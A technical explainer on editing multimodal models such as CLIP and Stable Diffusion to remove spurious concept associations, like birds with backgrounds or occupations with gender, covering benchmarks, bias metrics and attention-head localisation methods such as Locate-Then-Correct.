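# Editing learned links between words and images in multimodal models to decorrelate concepts

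## How multimodal models link words to images, and what decorrelating two concepts means

Multimodal models work with both images and text, and most learn how the two relate from huge collections of captioned pictures. If nearly all the ducks in a collection sit on ponds, the model learns to link the word "duck" to the bird, but it also learns an unintended link between ducks and water. Decorrelating two concepts means changing a model's internal vectors or weights so that one concept no longer makes the model infer or draw the other, while the model can still represent both. A concept here is any property that an image can show or a text can name, such as an object, a background, a style or a gender.

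CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, has a fair chance of labelling a duck in a forest as a landbird. The evidence comes from Waterbirds, a test set that combines bird photographs with land or water scenes from another collection (*Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, 2022). In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP correctly labelled 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. The size of the gap depends on the model. A CLIP model in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) fell from 92.0% to 50.7% on waterbirds, which is about as accurate as guessing between the two labels. The question is whether editing a model can remove the background's influence without damaging what the model has learned about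 birds, water, or anything else.

### CLIP

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each network, or encoder, turns its input into a vector (an embedding) in the same shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

Training works by matching. Take a batch of N images and their N captions. There are N × N ways to pair an image with a caption, and only N of them are right. For every pairing CLIP computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is their inner product divided by their lengths, so that only direction counts:

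sim(I, t) = ⟨f(I), g(t)⟩ / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

Here f is the image encoder and g is the text encoder. The training loss pushes the similarity up for the N true pairs and down for the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch held about 1.07 billion false pairings. Picking the right caption for an image out of 32,768 is hard, so any clue helps. If captions that mention mallards mostly come with photographs of water, the model can use the water as a clue, and the loss does not distinguish it from legitimate clues.

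The same similarity can also be used to classify images. A researcher writes one caption per class ("An image of a waterbird", "An image of a landbird"), embeds the captions, and chooses the class whose caption is closest to the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no further training or labelled examples.

Many CLIP models use a vision transformer as the image encoder. It cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds one extra vector, the class token, whose final value becomes the embedding of the whole image. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. One part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between positions by computing how much weight each position should give to every other, then adding up their transformed contents with those weights. The other part,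 a small network called an MLP, processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives, so every position carries a running sum through the network, called the residual stream.

The running sum makes the model easier to analyze in parts. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* that the final class token equals its starting value plus everything the heads and MLPs added to it. A linear map then carries the token into the space that images and captions share, so the embedding splits into one vector per head and one per MLP, and each vector can be compared with a caption just as the whole embedding can. The split counts only direct contributions, so it doesn't credit an early head for changing what a later head does.

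### Generators and chat models

A text-to-image generator turns words into a picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, describe the design behind Stable Diffusion, the generator used in much of the editing research. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a smaller array, the latent, and can restore the image from it. They then train a second network, the denoiser, to remove noise. They add random noise to a clean latent and penalise the squared difference between that noise and the network's prediction of it. To make a picture, the generator starts from pure noise, applies the denoiser repeatedly, and decodes the final latent into pixels.

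The prompt comes in through a text encoder, which may be CLIP's own or a language model's such as T5. The encoder produces one vector per token (a word or a piece of a word), and the denoiser takes these vectors in at its cross-attention layers. At such a layer every location in the half-finished image yields a query, Q, while every prompt token yields a key, K, and a value, V, all through multiplication with learned matrices. The layer outputs

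softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of a key. In words, the match between a location's query and a token's key decides how much of that token's value flows to that location. *A-STAR* (2023) plots these weights for a cat and a bird, and each word's weights fall on the part of the image where its animal appears. The matrices that make the keys and values take nothing but the encoded prompt as input, which makes them an obvious place to try an edit.

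Chat models that accept pictures usually connect an image encoder to a language model. LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, passes the image through CLIP's encoder and multiplies the output by a trained projection matrix to match the dimensions of the language model's word embeddings. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how an image's 576 patches become 576 "visual tokens", which are placed before the tokens of the user's question. The language model writes its answer from the combined sequence. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the CLIP encoder stays frozen throughout LLaVA's training. The language model therefore receives whatever information about ducks and ponds CLIP's patch vectors contain, in addition to having its own associations from text. Because LLaVA uses the patch vectors rather than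 the single embedding that CLIP compares with captions, an edit to that single embedding would not affect the chat model.

### Two concepts and the dependence between them

A simple model of the duck's case helps to show what an edit could change. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that CLIP's embedding of a scene is close to a sum of one vector per object. On artificial scenes with two objects, such sums accounted for 75% to 84% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings. Suppose that a bird photograph behaves similarly, so that f(I) ≈ b + s, with b for the bird and s for the scene behind it. Let w and l be the text embeddings of the "waterbird" and "landbird" captions, scaled to equal length. CLIP then chooses "waterbird" when

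⟨b, w − l⟩ + ⟨s, w − l⟩ > 0

The first term is the evidence from the bird, and the second is the contribution of the background. The model classifies the duck in the forest as a landbird when the second term is negative and outweighs the positive first term.

An edit could delete b, but the model would lose its information about the bird. It could delete s, which would remove the error but leave the model unable to find pictures of forests. Or it could keep both and bring ⟨s, w − l⟩ to zero, for instance by turning the caption vectors until their difference is at right angles to the directions along which backgrounds vary. Only this last edit is decorrelation in the strict sense. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction within the network by treating the class, the background and the association between them as separate representations. The sum makes editing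 look easier than it may be, though, because it gives the background the same effect whatever bird is in front of it. A real network may well have learned to use water only when there is a bird on it.

Concept erasure instead aims to make a concept unreadable from the representation. The usual standard is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited vectors better than a constant guess. For a yes-or-no concept, this is equivalent to examples with and without the concept having the same mean vector. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) describe the standard worry about erasure. Erasing gender from the representations of CVs may make a classifier worse at predicting professions, because some professions are correlated with gender in the data.

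This is not just a matter of clumsy methods. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a conflict between two kinds of erasure, and the core of it fits in a few lines. Let π₁ be the share of waterbirds among photographs with a water background, π₀ their share among photographs with a land background, and β = π₁ − π₀. Now ask that the background be linearly unreadable within each class, that is, among waterbirds alone and among landbirds alone. Then waterbirds have one mean vector m₁ whatever is behind them, and landbirds have one mean vector m₀. The mean over all water photographs is π₁m₁ + (1 − π₁)m₀, the mean over all land photographs is π₀m₁ + (1 − π₀)m₀, and the difference between the two is

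β(m₁ − m₀)

For the background to be unreadable across the whole dataset as well, this difference must be zero. That requires either β = 0, meaning birds and backgrounds are not associated in the data, or m₁ = m₀, meaning the linear signal that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds is gone. If birds and backgrounds are associated, an edit that keeps this signal cannot achieve both kinds of erasure.

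Part of the dependence between bird and background comes from the data, so editing the model cannot remove it. If 90% of the water photographs show waterbirds and 20% of the land photographs do, a person who knows only the bird can guess the background well above chance without the embedding. He et al. call this imputation and distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is what the embedding reveals about the background to someone who already knows the bird. It is therefore sensible to require that a decorrelated classifier's "waterbird" score not change with the background for a given kind of bird. An embedding can meet this requirement even if the background can still be read from it.

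A decorrelated image generator should draw women and men about equally often for "a photo of a doctor", but should still draw a man when the prompt asks for a male doctor. *SANER* (2024), a method for debiasing CLIP, tests both requirements by using its modified text encoder in Stable Diffusion. Many methods meet only the first requirement. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) describes debiased generators that draw a balanced mix of male and female doctors by default but often struggle to draw a male doctor when the prompt explicitly asks for one.

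### Which dependences are mistakes

Some links exist only because people happen to photograph certain things together. For example, *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) found that camels appear mostly in deserts in a standard image collection. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that CLIP confuses baby pacifiers with water bottles, with an accuracy discrepancy of 62.1% on pacifiers tied to the presence of a baby. This link can be removed because a pacifier doesn't need a baby in the image to be a pacifier.

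A model can represent horses and donkeys similarly even if they never appear in the same photograph, because they look alike. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, recorded the cross-attention activations that prompts produce in Stable Diffusion and estimated how much of a concept's region lies close to its neighbours. The estimate was 0.81 for horse and 0.27 for castle. The figure for horse is somewhat suspect, since the neighbour "mare" alone yields 0.78 and a mare is a horse. Even so, horses and donkeys overlap in meaning, and an edit that removed this overlap would make the model represent both animals less accurately. The prompt "a jockey at the racetrack", by contrast, produces a horse without mentioning one, because the model has linked separate things that occur together. Whether to remove that link is debatable, since riding horses is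 a jockey's job.

Some links are true. Pregnancy is associated with women, and an image generator that drew pregnant people as men half the time would be inaccurate, not fair. Researchers working on word embeddings faced this problem early. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) removed the gender component from gender-neutral words but kept it for words such as "grandmother", so that "she" still relates to "grandmother" as "he" does to "grandfather". Someone had to decide which words should be gender-neutral. Co-occurrence counts are not enough to make this distinction, because a stereotype and a fact can both show up as a strong correlation.

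### Where an association could sit

An association may lie in the geometry of the embeddings, like the inner product ⟨s, w − l⟩ above. Edits at this level have an encouraging precedent. CLIP's image encoder matches pictures of written words with photographs of the things they name, and *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) found subspaces that separate the encoder's ability to spell from its processing of natural images.

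However, earlier parts of the model produce an embedding's geometry. A few attention heads or neurons might add the unwanted component to the residual stream, in which case an editor could change only those. In an image generator, the link might be in the key and value matrices, which turn the vector for "doctor" into content that leads the model to draw a man.

The association may also have no single location. Wang and colleagues argue that a concept such as horse is spread over many context words, including jockey, saddle and racetrack, so suppressing the word "horse" leaves other words that can evoke it. The association also need not come from the text encoder. By their measure, nine of ten concepts overlap in the CLIP text embeddings of the generator SDXL, while the T5 encoder of another generator, FLUX, shows no measurable overlap for any of five. Yet erasing a concept from FLUX still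 damaged neighbouring concepts. They present the comparison as descriptive, not causal, which seems right because the two generators differ in much more than their text encoders.

### Moving a point and changing the manifold

The vectors of natural images are spread unevenly through the embedding space. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) assume that they concentrate on a manifold, a curved region with fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, and that the encoder and the data together determine its shape.

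One approach leaves the model's weights alone and moves the vector of a single image. For example, an edit might turn the vector of a duck in a forest into that of a duck on a pond. If the move follows the manifold, the result is a vector that some ordinary photograph could have produced. If it leaves the manifold, the later parts of the model get an input unlike those used in training. Either way, the manifold stays the same, and the encoder will treat the next duck in a forest exactly as before. Changing the encoder's weights instead changes the shape of the manifold itself and may move the vector of any image, including images that have nothing to do with ducks.

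Editing embeddings can be equivalent to editing weights. CLIP's last step multiplies by a projection matrix P, so multiplying every embedding by another matrix R is the same as replacing P with RP. The practical difference is how to check for harm. If the manifold of natural embeddings stays fixed, an editor can compare a moved embedding with the natural ones around it. Changing the weights moves those neighbours too, so the editor has to compare the new model's outputs with the old model's on the same inputs, across concepts the edit was not meant to change.

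## Stating the unwanted correlation and measuring it before the edit

The first step is to write down the one dependence the edit should remove, including its direction. "Ducks and water" is too vague because it covers at least two dependences. A water background can raise CLIP's score for "waterbird", and the word "duck" can make an image generator draw a pond. An edit may remove one and leave the other. A specific goal for the first would be "for a given kind of bird, the background should not change how often CLIP answers 'waterbird'".

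The editor should also list the uses in which the dependence is legitimate. In a blurred photograph of a distant bird, a lake is evidence about the species. Someone who searches for "a duck on a pond" wants both concepts to affect the results.

Some errors that look like unwanted correlations have other causes. *From What to How* (2025) reports over 220 CLIP failure cases on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes. They fall into four kinds: words with two meanings (a crane is a bird and a machine), compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the image, and unwanted visual correlations. Decorrelation can only help with the last kind.

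The next step is to measure the correlation on a test set with enough examples of every combination of the two concepts. The measurement may show that there is nothing to remove. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is often used to test for a link between gender and hair colour. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), an ordinary network trained on CelebA had 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in its worst group. But Yeo and colleagues found no significant gender bias on CelebA in zero-shot CLIP, so they left it out of their tests.

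Before editing, the editor also decides which abilities must survive and how much loss is acceptable. Otherwise it's too easy to report only the abilities that happened to survive. The images used to choose the edit should differ from those used to judge it. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) chose two thresholds from a grid of 2,400 combinations using the same bias score they later reported. They acknowledge the risk of circularity and add a comparison with randomly chosen heads.

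### Scores from a two-by-two table

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of class and unwanted attribute where the model does worst. The gap is the average accuracy minus the worst-group accuracy. Here is an invented test with 100 photographs in each group:

| Group | Answer "waterbird" | Answer "landbird" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Waterbird on land | 60 | 40 | 60% |
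| Landbird on water | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Landbird on land | 5 | 95 | 95% |

Worst-group accuracy is 60% and the plain average of the four groups is 81.25%, a gap of 21.25 points. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group by its share of the training data, in which most birds appear on their usual background. If the classes were equally common and 95% of each had its usual background, the same group accuracies would give an average of 91.4% and a gap of 31.4 points. Gaps from two papers are comparable only if both calculate the average in the same way.

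Cramér's V measures how strongly the model's answers depend on the group. Yasser and colleagues compute it separately for each true class. For every cell of the table, let O be the observed count and E the count expected if group and answer were independent, which is the row total times the column total divided by N, the number of images. Then

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √( χ² / (N · (min(G, K) − 1)) )

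where G is the number of groups and K the number of possible answers. V is 0 when the answers are distributed identically in every group. With two groups and two answers, it is 1 when the group fully determines the answer.

For the 200 waterbirds in the table, the column totals are 150 and 50, so if the answers didn't depend on the background, each background would have 75 "waterbird" answers and 25 "landbird" answers. All four cells differ from these expected counts by 15. That gives χ² = 2 × 225/75 + 2 × 225/25 = 24, and V = √(24/200) ≈ 0.35. The same calculation for the landbirds gives V ≈ 0.23.

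An edit can improve either worst-group accuracy or V without improving the other. Suppose an edit makes CLIP worse on waterbirds over water, so that it gets 60 of 100 right on either background. V for waterbirds falls to 0, the best possible score, though accuracy has not improved for any group. If an edit instead adds ten correct answers to each waterbird group, worst-group accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but the gap between backgrounds is still 30 points and V rises to 0.42. An editor therefore needs both numbers, and preferably the whole table.

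V also has a noise floor. Even if the groups do not differ, χ² averages about (G − 1)(K − 1), so a class with 360 images, two groups and 15 answers in use would have a V of about 0.2 by chance. Shuffling the group labels and recomputing V estimates this floor.

### Scores for retrieval and generation

When CLIP ranks images for a search, the usual concern is who appears at the top. Yeo and colleagues use MaxSkew@K:

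MaxSkew@K = max over g of log( r(g, K) / (1/|G|) )

Here r(g, K) is the share of the top K images that show group g, and |G| is the number of groups. If eight of the top ten results for "a photo of a doctor" show men and two show women, MaxSkew@10 is log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47. An even split gives 0, and ten men would give 0.69. Five pictures of men and five of women would also give 0 even if none of them were doctors, so MaxSkew is of little use without a measure of whether the results fit the query.

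For an image generator, the editor generates many images from one prompt, each from different starting noise, and measures the share that show the attribute. For n images and a true share p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 images and a share of one half. A change from 50% to 58% women in 100 images is weak evidence of a real difference. If CLIP labels the images, its own correlations may bias the measurement. The editor should measure the share for both a neutral prompt ("a photo of a doctor") and explicit ones ("a photo of a male doctor").

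### Waterbirds, CounterAnimal and FACET

Waterbirds is the closest of the three to a controlled experiment. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs along hand-made outlines and pasted them onto oceans and lakes or onto bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each class has its usual background, while the test set splits each class evenly between land and water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose just 1.2 points of its weighted average accuracy. Trained networks showed a similar gap between average and worst-group accuracy, with 97.3% and 60.0% when trained to convergence and 93.8% and 6.7% when stopped early.

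Zero-shot CLIP never trains on these images, so any gap between its average and worst-group accuracy comes from its own training data. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* gives four accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP. The worst-group accuracy is 70.1% and the plain average is 87.0%, a gap of 16.9 points.

Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto chosen backgrounds. It can show that the background changes CLIP's answers, but not how large the effect is in ordinary photographs, because the cut-outs have odd edges and lighting. It also has only two classes, and results depend on the mix of species within each group. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the species in the smallest group, the worst-group accuracy of one training method, PDE, dropped by about 34.7%. Some of the original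 labels are also wrong, and the same paper tests on a version with corrected labels.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built the CounterAnimal dataset from real animal photographs on the nature-observation site iNaturalist. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, ran one CLIP model on the photographs, and kept the classes in which accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each class, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group. The dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model used for this selection correctly classified 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% on grass.

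Choosing test photographs because a model fails on them exaggerates that model's drop in accuracy. The CLIP model used to choose the photographs had the largest drop of all the CLIP models tested, 30.18 points, while a larger model trained on the same data dropped by 17.59. Every other CLIP model also dropped by at least 9.39 points, so the effect isn't just an artefact of the selection. The claim that ordinary ImageNet classifiers are more robust than CLIP is weaker, because the photographs weren't selected for those classifiers' failures. A drop of a few points can also be a large relative loss if accuracy was low to begin with. When LLaVA chose among 20 labels, its accuracy fell by only 10 points, but it started at 40.06%, so it lost a quarter of its correct answers.

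Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, question whether the drop in accuracy measures reliance on backgrounds. They grouped the patches of each image by similarity, hid one group at a time from CLIP's attention, and recorded how much the image's match with the caption fell. Then they checked whether the regions that affected the match were on the animal or behind it. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the proportion they attributed to the background was nearly the same, at 6.23% and 7.26%. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

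This doesn't fully rule out the background as a cause. When two animals look alike, a small contribution from the grass may change the answer even though most of the match comes from the animal, and the method would attribute that error to the animal. Still, the drop on CounterAnimal also reflects differences in pose, viewpoint and scale, so editing the link to the background is unlikely to eliminate it. Agarwal and colleagues built a more controlled test, COVAR, by using an image editor to redraw photographs from 33 ImageNet classes with 20 backgrounds each. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, with almost no loss in some classes and more than 50 points in others.

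The easy and hard groups can also be used to test how well an edit generalises. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for edits to image representations, fits each edit on the easy photographs and tests it on the hard ones. This is demanding because the edit is fitted without any photographs of an animal in its unusual setting.

In *FACET* (2023), Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues asked trained annotators to label 50,000 people in 32,000 images with one of 52 classes, mostly occupations and pastimes, and with perceived gender presentation, age and skin tone. They then compared a model's recall, the share of a class that it recognises, between groups. CLIP's recall was 21.7 percentage points higher for dancers whom annotators perceived as women than for those perceived as men, and 16.4 points higher for gardeners perceived as men than for those perceived as women. Yasser and colleagues found that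 a larger CLIP model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, against 39.4% of male doctors.

These gaps do not isolate the effect of gender, because the men and women in the photos are different people, and their clothes, setting and framing may also differ. Some labels are uncertain too, and annotators could give a second class to someone in scrubs who might be a doctor or a nurse. Group sizes also limit the comparison, since annotators perceived 67% of the people as men, 21% as women, and only 95 people as outside the gender binary. To get reliable statistics, *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* keeps only the 18 occupations with at least 1,000 images. These do not include doctor or nurse, so the test omits the stereotype that most people would want to check. FACET's rules also prohibit training on its annotations, so anyone who needs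 labelled examples to fit an edit has to find them elsewhere.

### Word co-occurrence and a fine-tuning baseline

These test sets start from associations that someone thought of in advance. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, start from the training captions instead. They took the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs, reduced each word to its dictionary form, and kept the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times. For each pair of words they computed the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

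PMI(a, b) = log( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) )

If "duck" and "pond" each appeared in one caption in a thousand, they would appear together by chance in one in a million. If they actually appeared together in one in 50,000, their PMI would be log 20, or about 3. Dividing by the separate frequencies matters because CLIP also does worse on rare things, and a rare pair often consists of rare words. Qu and Xie divide their counts by the number of words and word pairs in the vocabulary instead of the number of captions. Because this shifts every PMI by the same constant, only differences between pairs are informative, and even "breakfast" and "banana" have a PMI of −17.9.

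For their first test, GenPairs, they sampled 200,000 pairs of an ImageNet class and another word, had a language model write a caption for each pair, and used the image generator Flux to make a picture from each caption. CLIP's accuracy on the ImageNet class correlated with the pair's PMI at r = 0.97. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the top 5% of PMI values than for the bottom 5%. However, Flux may draw unusual combinations badly, which would also lower CLIP's accuracy.

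The second test, ImageNet-Paste, mostly avoids this problem because the main object comes from a real photograph. Qu and Xie generated the second object on a white background, made the background transparent, shrank the object to at most 10% of the photograph's size, and pasted it at a random place. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.75, and the accuracy gap between the top and bottom 5% was 10 points. So adding a small object makes CLIP more likely to misname the main object if the two rarely share a caption. The study doesn't prove that the captions cause the effect, since nobody retrained CLIP on captions with different co-occurrences. Low-PMI objects might be more distracting for some other reason.

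As a simple remedy, Qu and Xie then added a classification layer to CLIP and fine-tuned the whole model on ImageNet for ten epochs, pasting objects into the training images. On edited images held out from training, the 10-point gap fell to 1 point. The 10-point gap was measured on zero-shot CLIP, so ordinary ImageNet training may account for part of the fall. On GenPairs, fine-tuning with pasted objects gave almost the same result as fine-tuning on unedited images. The model may have learned to ignore small pasted objects without losing the association more generally.

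An edit to CLIP's representations should beat the fine-tuning baseline. The fine-tuning took seven hours on four A100 graphics processors, which is a modest amount of compute for a research group. An edit that leaves a 4-point gap on ImageNet-Paste is worse than fine-tuning at the narrow task, so it needs some other advantage, such as less damage or a gain that carries over to GenPairs.

The association also affects chat models. On open-ended questions about images, a version of LLaVA built on CLIP was 15 points more accurate for the highest-PMI questions than for the lowest. When the right answer was "yes", it also said "yes" more often if the concepts in the question commonly occur together. A test of a chat model therefore needs questions about absent objects, where a bias toward "yes" lowers the score instead of raising it.

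### Tests for damage

The edit is most likely to damage concepts close to the edited ones. After decorrelating ducks from water, an editor should test swans, herons, lakes and boats separately. Average ImageNet accuracy would barely show this damage, because if five related classes lost 20 points each, the average over 1,000 classes would fall by only 0.1 points.

An edit can damage unrelated concepts without lowering average accuracy, for example if it makes 3% of the answers wrong and corrects another 3%. The editor should run the original and edited models on the same images, count the answers that changed, and look at the classes with the largest drops in accuracy.

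Measuring general ability requires at least one classification test and one retrieval test. An edit could erase the difference between "a duck on a pond" and "a duck on a lawn" without changing any ImageNet answers, which would make image search worse. A combined score could hide this, because a four-point gain in classification would cancel a four-point loss in retrieval.

Legitimate uses of the attribute need to be tested with their own queries. To test fairness in retrieval, *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* replaces words such as "woman" in the captions with "person". This detects skew, but a model that had lost all knowledge of gender could pass. The test therefore also needs the original captions, with a separate score for those that mention gender. If those captions made up 2% of the queries and their success rate fell from 80% to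 50%, the overall rate would drop by only 0.6 percentage points.

Finally, the bias may move to another class. Yasser and colleagues disabled four attention heads that they had linked to gender. Accuracy on doctors rose by 7.6 points, but accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 because the model now mistook more nurses for doctors. Overall accuracy rose from 64.30% to 64.72%, which hides the loss on nurses. Bias can also move to another attribute. Disabling only the most influential of these heads slightly raised Cramér's V for age among guards, from 0.238 to 0.252, which a test limited to gender would have missed.

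## Locating associations in CLIP and in chat models that read images

After measuring an unwanted correlation, an editor has to find the parts of the model that produce it. This is easier in CLIP, because its image embedding can be split into contributions from separate attention heads. It is harder in chat models, where an association may be in the image encoder, the language model, or both.

### The image embedding as a sum over heads

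Gandelsman and colleagues write the image embedding, before CLIP scales it to unit length, as

f(I) = P z + Σₖ Σₕ cₖₕ + Σₖ mₖ

Here z is the starting value of the class token, P is the matrix that maps into the space shared with captions, cₖₕ is the direct contribution of head h in layer k, and mₖ is that of the layer's MLP. A head's contribution is also a sum, this time over the positions i in the image:

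cₖₕ = Σᵢ αᵢ P Wₖₕ xᵢ

The vector xᵢ is the layer's input at position i, and αᵢ is the weight the class token gives to that position. The head's value-output matrix, Wₖₕ, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that is treated separately.

CLIP labels an image "waterbird" if ⟨f(I), w − l⟩ is positive and "landbird" if it is negative, where w and l are again the embeddings of the two captions. Because f(I) is a sum, each head contributes its own term, ⟨cₖₕ, w − l⟩. Suppose that for the duck in the forest, the heads that respond to the bird contribute a total of +0.03 and one head that responds to the background contributes −0.04. The sum is −0.01, so CLIP labels the image "landbird".

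A common way to test such a head is mean ablation, which replaces its contribution to every image with its average contribution over a set of images. The choice of set can change the result. If the background head gives +0.04 on water and −0.04 on land, and half the images show each, its average is 0 and the duck's total rises to +0.03. If 80% of the images show land, the average is −0.024 and the total is only +0.006.

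Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation to find which parts of CLIP directly affect its accuracy. When they replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs in a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14) with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to every attention layer before the last four also made little difference, but including the last four reduced accuracy drastically. This narrows the search to the 64 heads in those four layers, out of 384 in the model. An association may still form earlier in the model, because this test doesn't measure indirect effects.

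### Labelling heads with text

TextSpan, an algorithm from the same paper, describes each head with the sentences that best account for how its output varies. Its inputs are the head's outputs for many images and a pool of candidate descriptions, here 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. TextSpan computes the inner product of each description with every output and picks the description whose inner products vary most across images. It then removes that direction from the outputs and the other descriptions and repeats, so that each round finds variation the earlier ones didn't cover.

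Sixty descriptions per head preserve most of the information the classifier uses. Gandelsman and colleagues projected each late head's output onto the directions for its 60 descriptions and replaced all other contributions with their averages. The large model still reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet.

Some heads get a coherent set of descriptions. The top descriptions for one head in layer 23 are about the number of people or objects in the picture, while those for a head in layer 21 name places such as Seoul, Cyprus and Rio de Janeiro. Other heads get a mixture, which may be because they have no single role, the pool lacks the right description, or several heads make sense only when considered together.

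To reduce the influence of the background on Waterbirds, Gandelsman and colleagues read the labels, picked out the heads that seemed to be about location, and mean-ablated them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% in the large model, from 45.6% to 57.5% in the base model (ViT-B/16), and from 37.2% to 43.3% in the huge model (ViT-H/14). As a control, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result, which was 57.7% in the large model, 52.3% in the base model and 37.0% in the huge model. Taking the best of five makes this a demanding control, but ablating random heads still produced more than half of the gain in the base model, so not all of the improvement there is evidence of good localisation.

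The size of the gain also varies between papers, so results are only safe to compare within one paper. When Yeo and colleagues reran the method, the large model's score rose from 44.5% to 61.8%. Their unedited huge model scored 50.3%, higher than Gandelsman and colleagues' edited huge model. One likely reason for the variation is that a person decides which heads count as location heads, and two people may disagree.

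A more basic limitation is that a label describes what a head's output varies with, not whether the classifier misuses it. A head labelled with places carries information about places, so ablating it removes some of the information about the scene as well as the scene's link with the bird.

### Locate-Then-Correct

Yeo and colleagues wanted to avoid reading labels by hand, so their method, Locate-Then-Correct, finds heads by comparing CLIP's mistakes with its correct predictions. It uses the same per-head terms, each the difference between a head's inner products with the two captions. For each image, the head with the largest contribution to the class in question scores 1 and every other head scores 0. A head's average score over a set of images is the fraction of those images on which it contributed most.

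The comparison uses only mismatched images, such as waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, where the background favours the wrong class. CLIP presumably gets these images right only when the heads that respond to the bird outweigh the background. The method therefore subtracts each head's share among correct answers from its share among wrong ones. A head counts as spurious if the difference is above 1/n and as a class head if it is below −1/n, where n is the number of heads that came first at least once. In the large model this leaves one spurious head and two class heads.

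Restricting the method to mismatched images was essential for the base model. When Yeo and colleagues used all the images, worst-group accuracy fell from the unedited model's 49.7% to 15%, because the method misidentified background heads as class heads and strengthened them.

The correction has two steps. The first is to mean-ablate the spurious heads. (Setting them to zero worked equally well.) The second is to strengthen the class heads. GPT-4o lists visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and each difference becomes a direction u of length 1, the scaled difference between the embeddings of two short descriptions. The method then replaces a class head's output c with

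c + ⟨c, u⟩ u

which doubles the part of c that lies along u. Oddly, the example pair in the paper is "water background" and "land background", the very cue that the edit is meant to suppress. If such pairs were really among the directions, the second step would only help because the chosen heads contain little background information to amplify.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for the two steps and for several trained alternatives. The plain probe is a small classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings. JTT ("just train twice") trains the same kind of classifier but repeats the mismatched images many times. The contrastive adapter trains a small network on top of CLIP.

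| Method | Base | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Both steps on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |
| Ablation only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Strengthening only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Plain probe | 35.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
| JTT | 72.3 | 81.6 | 85.7 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.2 | 83.7 | 87.5 |
| JTT with Locate-Then-Correct | 86.4 | 89.6 | 89.1 |

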